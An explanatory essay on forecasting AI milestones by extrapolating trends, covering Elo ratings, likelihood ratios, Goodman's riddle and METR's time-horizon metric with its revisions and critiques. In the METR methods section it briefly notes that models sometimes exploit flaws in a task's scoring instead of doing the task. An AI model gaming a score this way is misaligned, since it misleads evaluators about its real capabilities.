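# Why "the trend will continue" is weak evidence for AI milestones, and how to turn it into a testable forecast

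## What "the trend will continue" leaves unsaid

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures a quantity over several years, fits a line or curve to the measurements, and extends it to predict future values. Demographers project population this way. Researchers, company executives and journalists do much the same with artificial intelligence (AI), using quantities such as test scores, ratings in games like chess, the computing power used to train a system, and the length of the tasks a system can finish alone.

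In everyday argument, people usually reduce the method to one sentence: "The trend will continue, so AI will do X by year Y." X is the milestone, the event being forecast, such as a program beating the world chess champion. People who follow the same field can forecast very different dates for the same milestone. According to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, one leading programmer thought superhuman play in the board game Go was a decade away, while another had estimated four years by extending the trend as of 2011.

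In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if the exponential continues, it cannot be more than a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially everything" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This is more careful than most versions of the argument, because Amodei makes the forecast conditional, grants that the trend may not continue, and points to a decade-long record. *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay the quotation comes from, also defines much of the milestone. It describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface available to a person working remotely, although "most relevant fields" is a lower bar than "essentially everything". It remains unclear which quantity has been growing exponentially and what value of it corresponds to outdoing Nobel laureates, and "a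 few years" has no stated upper limit.

### The missing items

Checking such a forecast, or betting on it, requires a metric, a baseline, a threshold, a trend shape, a date and an error range in addition to the milestone. These are easiest to illustrate with competitive games, because they have a standard metric, the Elo rating.

An Elo rating is a score that a rating body computes from game results, so that the gap between two players predicts how they will fare against each other. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, then

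expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. With no gap the expected score is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Only differences matter: add 1,000 points to everybody and no prediction changes. The International Chess Federation works from printed tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to them. In the tables of FIDE (2023) a gap of 99 to 106 points likewise corresponds to 0.64 and a gap of 198 to 206 to 0.76. The two drift apart slightly at wider gaps, so that a 400-point lead is worth 91% by the formula and 92% by the table.

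In a hypothetical board game, programs have been getting closer to the human champion's level of play. A complete forecast made at the start of 2026 might look like this:

| Item | What the forecaster has to state | Entry for the invented game |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The quantity whose change over time is the trend, and the rule for measuring it | Elo rating of the best program, from games against human professionals |
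| Baseline | The point from which change counts: start of the data, systems included, hardware, money and effort allowed | From the start of 2020; programs running on one desktop computer |
| Threshold | The value of the metric at which the milestone counts as reached | 2800, the champion's rating |
| Trend shape | The mathematical form of the curve | Linear: 2300 at the start of 2020, 2600 at the start of 2026, so 50 points a year |
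| Date | When the curve meets the threshold, and the deadline Y | Start of 2030; deadline at the end of 2030 |
| Error range | A span of dates with a stated probability | 80% chance that the crossing falls in the years 2028 to 2032 |

Small changes to the table's entries can move the date by years. Suppose one forecaster also allows programs that run on a large cluster, and the extra hardware adds 150 points. The best program is then rated 2750 and reaches the champion at the start of 2027. Another forecaster requires a 64% expected score before calling the champion beaten, because equal ratings mean only an even match. That raises the threshold to 2900 and moves the date to the start of 2032. A third changes only the straight-line assumption, expecting each year's gain to be a tenth smaller than the last, and gets the second half of 2031. All three expect progress to continue, but if the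 deadline is the end of 2030, the first is forecasting success and the other two are forecasting failure.

Calling progress "exponential" does not specify a curve unless the speaker also names the metric. For example, a program that gains a steady 50 Elo points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Its odds against a fixed opponent (expected score divided by one minus the expected score) equal 10^(d/400), where d is its rating minus the opponent's, so they multiply by about 1.33 every year.

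The milestone needs careful wording too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from one survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Even within one definition, the framing of the question shifted answers by 10 to 15 years. These are survey opinions, not extrapolations from a trend, but a trend claim about a loosely worded milestone is ambiguous in the same way. Clear definitions do not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

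### How much a listener learns from the bare claim

An unspecified claim may turn out to be right. The difficulty is how little anyone learns from hearing it. Probability theory has a measure for this, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | milestone by Y) / P(evidence | no milestone by Y)

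Suppose a listener thinks there is a one in three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, that a program will beat the champion of the invented game by the end of 2030. An enthusiast then says that the trend will continue. Suppose enthusiasts say this in 90% of the cases where the milestone arrives on time and in 90% of the cases where it doesn't, because they are responding to a recent run of good results that looks the same either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the listener should stay at one in three. If enthusiasts say it in only 80% of the cases where the milestone doesn't arrive on time, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the listener's estimate should rise to 36%.

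Sceptics often reply that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start out exponential and then flatten. Scott Alexander complains about this slogan in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), though he grants that it is technically true. It would be true whether the trend flattened next month or long after the milestone, so it doesn't help predict what will happen by year Y either.

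However, "the trend will continue" is good evidence by itself when it comes from an expert who says this selectively and has said it only about trends that did continue. The strength of the evidence then depends on the expert's record, so someone must have kept one.

Now let the forecaster hand over the completed table instead. The listener can look up the ratings, and can also ask how the same procedure has done before. That is a back-test: run the method on data up to some past date and compare its forecast with what followed. Say the back-test covers 60 past cases from comparable games (the figures are invented). In 20 of them the milestone arrived within five years, and in 15 of those 20 the extended line had met the threshold inside the five years. In the other 40 cases the milestone did not arrive in time, and the line had wrongly met the threshold in 6. The likelihood ratio of a line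 that crosses in time is

(15/20) / (6/40) = 0.75 / 0.15 = 5

so the listener's odds go from 1 to 2 up to 5 to 2, a probability of 71%. A direct count agrees, since the line crossed in time in 21 cases and the milestone followed in 15 of them.

The check could also have gone against the forecaster. If the ratings had put the crossing in 2034, the ratio would have been 0.25/0.85, about 0.29, and the listener's probability would have dropped from one in three to 13%. Because the ratings could have come out that way, they count as evidence when they favor the forecast. The enthusiast would have made the same announcement in either case.

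The 71% is only as reliable as the 60 cases it is based on, and nobody has 60 cases for the larger AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without enough cases, a listener has to guess the two probabilities, but can at least discuss each one with the forecaster.

### Which description of the past continues

Even with perfect data, "it will go on in the same way" is not yet a prediction. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman wrote that "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," and he showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are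 green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Both generalisations continue the past pattern, but for an emerald first examined after t, the first predicts green and the second predicts blue.

A natural objection to "grue" is that its definition contains a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the language one starts from. If "bleen" means blue if examined before t and otherwise green, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would find the date in our word. Goodman's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out clearly, was entrenchment. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, the one whose terms people have used in many earlier projections takes precedence. This favors "green", which has a very long history of such use, over "grue", which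 has none. Philosophers still dispute whether entrenchment justifies the choice or only describes habit.

Technology forecasters face a less exotic version of the riddle. In the invented game, "programs gain 50 points a year" fits the record from 2020 to 2026. If developers also doubled their computing budgets every year, "programs gain 50 points per doubling of the budget" fits it just as well. Neither description is contrived, but they predict different results for the first year in which budgets don't grow. Entrenchment gives little guidance here, because most measures of AI are too new to have much history of successful projection.

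*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) recounts how forecasters have more than once relied on the wrong description of AI. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. That was true of most earlier software, until deep learning produced systems that learn their own procedures from examples. Economists next described AI as a technology for making prediction cheap, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write and draw. Erdil thinks that treating future AI as better "generative AI" repeats the error. Extrapolation can also yield very late dates. In 2012, Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and got a wait of a century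 or more.

### In defence of extrapolation

Erdil still calls fitting simple models to past data a well-tested approach, and considers it often the more reliable one for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. Others who doubt that a trend line can show when powerful AI will arrive make similar concessions. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky counts extrapolating a long-running trend among the better ways to make a forecast, such as predicting the year when world population will reach 10 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two, in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of such systems. They add that nobody knows which height on the line matters.

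The general record of forecasting gives extrapolation some support. Brundage reads the literature as showing that quantitative technology forecasts have usually beaten qualitative ones. But CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* found that a crowd of forecasters beat the projections on 50% of the metrics and lost on 19%.

Another argument for continuation requires no understanding of the trend. Alexander proposes assuming by default that a process will go on for about as long as it already has, because an observer who arrives at a random moment in a trend is unlikely to have arrived just before its end. On the simplest version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it stops within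 two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. For the invented game, with six years of steady gains and four still to go, the chance that the gains last those four years is 6/10. This is a respectable default, but computing it requires a start date, a rate and a threshold, and better knowledge of what drives the gains overrides it.

Karnofsky also shows how extrapolation can warn of something that has no visible precedent. In January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and no overflowing hospitals, but case counts were growing exponentially, and some people foresaw the emergency by projecting them forward. Water that has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but it will still boil at 212°. In both examples the forecaster can count or measure a quantity, and for water the threshold is also known from physics.

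Karnofsky could find no equivalent of the thermometer for AI. Progress would have been easier to measure if systems had passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate at a steady pace. But a program beat the best human chess player in 1997, long before software could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, which was still the subject of a public contest in 2013. One could chart "AI impressiveness" climbing towards a line that marks transformative AI, but Karnofsky knew of no definition of the vertical axis that experts would not fiercely dispute.

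## Choose the metric

Even when everyone agrees on a test, a forecaster still has to decide how to express the results, and that decision can change the apparent speed of progress. Suppose an invented test consists of problems with ten steps each, and each year's best program is better at single steps than the last:

| Year | Log-odds of a correct step | Steps correct | Whole problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
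| 1 | −1 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 7 | 5 | 99% | 94% |

All three columns describe the same seven programs. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of steps the program gets right. They rise at a constant rate. The share of correct steps climbs quickly at first and seems to stall after year 5. The share of whole problems solved, which equals p^10 if the steps succeed or fail independently, stays near zero for two years and then rises sharply.

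Percentages bend like this because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling. An increase of one unit of log-odds adds 23 percentage points to a score of 50% but only 3 to a score of 95%. Elo ratings use the same scale as log-odds in smaller units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of log-odds.

Converting scores to log-odds straightens the curve but cannot add information that the test didn't capture. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 right to 51 raises the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises them by 0.70, so one mislabelled question near the top can look like a big advance. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100% once a test is too easy to separate them, or "saturated". It adds that models now improve so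 fast that they spend little time in the middle range of scores, where a test is most informative.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The bend in percentage scores was central to a dispute about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

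Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-3 models had seemed to improve abruptly on arithmetic problems, but the improvement became smooth when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a count of wrong symbols in the answer. When they made the test larger, they found that even the small models beat chance, by margins the original test was too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a big collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

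Wei replied that the harsh score is often the one people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Later work also found jumps that remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size, and found that on some tasks they stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice results are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, which can't be worked out from how much it gives to the right one.

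So a smooth metric can show a trend that a harsh one hides, but a smooth metric does not always exist. In the invented test, a forecaster with only the last column for years 1 and 2 would have had no trend to extend, but one with the log-odds of single steps could have forecast 83% for year 6, if the steps were independent.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A metric in units of time has no built-in maximum. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one called the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The trend in time horizons has become the most widely cited in AI forecasting.

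To measure task length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimates the length of tasks that nobody has completed under reliable timing. The tasks take anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours. They are self-contained, and a program can score them.

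Each model then attempts every task several times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. Staff check suspicious successes, because models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Next METR fits a curve for each model, linking its success rate to task length. As METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

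p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent and the logarithm of its length in place of the opponent's rating. The value h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

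Finally, METR regresses the logarithm of the models' horizons on their release dates, using only models that led the field when they came out. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and the slope gives the doubling time. The original study found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for how long an AI can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the material, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knows the project would need less time. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded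 on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Half the time or four times in five

The choice of success rate greatly changes the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was first estimated to have a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart, which implies a shallow success curve (β of about 0.58). If both horizons double every 131 days (METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2023), the 80% horizon will reach a given task length about 15 months after the 50% horizon does.

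METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which supports the assumption of equal growth. But they are not independent measurements, because both come from the same fitted curve. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors explains that the curve has only two parameters, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The March analysis shows that the 50% horizon can also fall when a model has more successes. When the analyst altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line sooner.

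Horizons at higher success rates matter for work where errors have serious consequences, but they are much harder to measure. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

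### What happened when METR changed the measure

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also switched to different software for running the tests and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

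Changing the suite changed the measured growth between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released about 32 months apart. Their horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes on the old suite, or 5.7 doublings, and 3.5 and 320 minutes on the new one, or 6.5 doublings. Progress therefore looks faster on the new suite, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and describes this as a natural consequence of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. The 95% ranges for the doubling time overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one. Over the whole period since 2019 the doubling time stayed at 196 days, though METR had to keep the old estimates for the earliest models.

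Other choices mostly change the horizons but not the trend. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The March analysis also tried about a dozen other reasonable curves, across which Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. In November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

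The trend is steadier because a constant error doesn't change its slope. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the whole line on the logarithmic plot shifts upwards. An error that grows with task length does change the slope, though not by much over a long enough range. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error that builds up from the shortest tasks to the longest adds or removes only one doubling in 13. The last two or three years of data contain far fewer doublings, so one spurious doubling matters more. A colleague of the January note's author raised this worry about the apparent speed-up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

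Defining the horizon differently can change the trend substantially. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's own testers had an estimated success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks. The essay therefore replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with a human baseline, so the horizon is the longest task on which the model is at least as reliable as the testers. For GPT-5 that was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The human-baseline horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends continue exponentially, the human-baseline horizon reaches one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

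The formula for the crossing point shows why it moves so fast. Write h₁ and β₁ for the model's curve and h₂ and β₂ for the human one. The curves cross at the length t for which

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

Success had been falling more steeply with task length for models than for people, but the gap between the two slopes, β₁ and β₂, was narrowing. As the slopes converge, the denominator in the formula for the horizon t goes to zero and t goes to infinity. The slopes were nearly equal for Claude Opus 4.5, and a reader calculated a horizon of more than 800,000 years, under the heading *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The essay's author replied that METR needs better human baselines, and that a stronger baseline would delay the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

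A comparison with people is closer to what many forecasters want to know than a fixed 50% success rate. But this metric depends heavily on how often paid testers failed at long tasks, and METR downplays those failure rates because the testers had weak incentives to finish. The metric is also hard to use in a scorable forecast, because one new model can move it from hours to geological timescales.

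### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and by early 2026 it had too few of them. After the January revision, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

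Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in May. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes it as reaching the upper edge of METR's range, roughly 16 hours. On the day METR added the model, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. Unlike a percentage score, which flattens near 100% when a test saturates, the time horizon estimate can keep rising as the hard tasks run out, and the only warning is a widening error range.

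METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A doubling time measured on the new tasks is not directly comparable with January's 131 days, because both the tasks and the models changed. The January results had already shown that changing the tasks can shift the doubling time by a month.

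Models did worse when the work called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show.

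Epoch AI had found the same divide when it looked for a recent speed-up in AI progress. Three of its metrics showed one, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics. A fourth metric, which tests models without external tools, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. Whether AI progress has accelerated therefore depends partly on the kind of task the metric contains.

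### Criticisms of the METR graph

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Part of the case is that the tasks are unrealistic: they involve no other people, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and the surroundings don't change. The original study rated its tasks on 16 such factors of "messiness", and no model then available succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR had published the figures itself, and it agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The objection is a strong reason not to equate an eight-hour horizon with a day's work in an ordinary job, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate, unless progress on messy tasks is slower.

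METR points to similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by sight, for instance, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Witkin replies in the publication Transformer that those measurements share the same faults: many rely on guessed task lengths, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, the similarity between the trends is weaker confirmation than it seems.

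Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers, and counts solutions available online for about a third of the task families from METR's main source of tasks. METR counts 34 tasks, about 15% of its revised suite, whose statements and solutions are public. When it dropped them, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the dropped tasks included a handful of AI research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

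The human timings are a weaker point. Witkin counts 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, about three per task, by engineers recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. Hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, although there were bonuses for speed. METR's March analysis confirms that the times are noisy, with 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of the true length. If the engineers were slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be inflated but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler identifies a bias that might affect the doubling time. If stronger engineers took on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Testing for this requires data that METR has not released.

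The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the design and execution of METR's study in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after the study appeared. After the Mythos result, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. He also argued that the tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success, that the graph covers only software, and that it cannot show whether gains come from the models or from tools such as code interpreters. He is right that 80% horizons are far shorter. A forecaster can meet the objection to 50%, at least up to 80%, by naming the success rate the milestone requires and accepting the later date. METR's suite is too small and not clean enough to measure 95% reliability, so the headroom there is of little use. The source of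 the gains doesn't affect a forecast about models together with their tools, but it matters to anyone who expects the trend to continue because companies are building bigger models.

### Tests for a metric

A forecaster should choose the metric before forecasting the date. Suppose five metrics seem relevant to a milestone, and each has a 20% chance of crossing its threshold by the deadline through noise alone. If they are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so someone who picks the metric afterwards can usually find a success. Related metrics leave less room for this, but the two definitions of the time horizon still give dates almost four years apart for reaching a one-month task length.

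The metric also needs room above the current best, and a known doubling time lets one estimate how long that room will last. In January 2026 the leading horizon on METR's revised suite was 320 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, which is three times as long, or 1.6 doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, the suite would last about seven months from the model's release, until June. METR posted its notice on 8 May. The original study extrapolated its trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, around 2030, but a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours could not confirm a horizon that long.

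The people who maintain a metric have good reasons to change it, so a forecast should name the version, for example "50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1, as METR publishes it", and state in advance what happens if METR retires that version. The cleanest solution is to measure the same models under both versions, as METR did for 14 models in January, and restate the forecast in the new units.

Finally, the metric has to relate to the event being forecast. In competitive games, an Elo lead translates directly into a chance of winning. METR's horizon is closely tied to self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark, and more loosely to whole jobs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from it far exceed what AI manages on real research work inside companies. This requirement often conflicts with the need for a usable trend. In the invented ten-step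 test, success on whole problems is closest to what a user wants, but it shows almost no progress in the first two years. The forecaster can track success on single steps instead, but then has to show how it translates into success on whole problems.

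## Fix the baseline

METR's 50% time horizon has three growth rates, depending on where the data start. Besides the doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, the January revision by METR gives one of 89 days since 2024. For a distant threshold, the difference is large. A working month of 167 hours is 31 times as long as the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Since log₂ 31 is about 5, the horizon has to double five times:

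| Data start in | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The published error ranges don't cover this choice. The 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 puts the crossing between May 2027 and February 2028, and both of the other dates fall outside that period. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and at 131 days per doubling, those two values give crossing dates nine months apart.

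### Where the data should start

A start in 2019 uses the most data and spans several changes in how companies build models, which helps if the forecast has to hold through further changes. But the first three points of the 196-day trend (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) still come from the old suite. All the points from 2023 on come from the same tasks. A start in 2024 leaves the fewest models, and METR gives no error range for it. On the old suite, the figure for a 2024 start was 109 days.

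A known change in method could justify the late start. In 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the three metrics where Epoch AI found a speed-up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This is a better argument for a late start than a visible bend in the plot, because we know what changed.

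It doesn't settle the exact date. Another analysis by Epoch AI found the break in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, but in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, so the speed-up on the index began five months before its supposed cause. Epoch also notes that several things changed within a few months of each other, including how much computing power models used while answering. The faster rate may not last, because companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it took up a small part of their training budgets, but they can't once it takes up most of them.

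A forecast from January 2026 shows how much can depend on the year a trend line starts. The forecaster, who now works at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. On the old suite, which was still current then, a trend line starting in 2023 would have given about 26 hours, and one starting in 2024 about 62. In February METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecaster's guess for December rose to over 100 hours, far beyond what METR's suite can measure.

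The shortest window would have done better here, but a forecaster who picks the window after looking at the data will be too confident. Suppose horizons grow by two doublings a year on average, and the measured growth in any single year is equally likely to be one doubling or three. An enthusiast calculates the average growth over the last one, two and three years and reports the highest. On average, this gives about 2.4 doublings a year. A sceptic who reports the lowest gets about 1.6. The usual error range for a fitted line doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the forecaster chose the window before looking at the data.

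Epoch guarded against this by back-testing each description repeatedly, adding one observation to the data each time. It also decided beforehand that six months would be the main forecasting distance. If there are too few models for such a test, a forecaster can at least publish the date for every defensible window, or combine the dates using weights. Equal weights on the three dates in the table give October 2027.

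### Which systems count

METR's trend is based on record-setting models, so it describes the best available model, not the typical one. Epoch's main conclusions held under all four rules it tried for selecting its data. One rule kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in a value for every day between records, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

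Companies' combined revenue growth can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

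METR's time horizon chart covers only publicly available models, and not all of those. In August 2026, it still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A company's internal model could therefore pass a threshold months before the chart showed it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

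On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an unusually close outside look at unreleased models. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, METR had access to internal models' test scores, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

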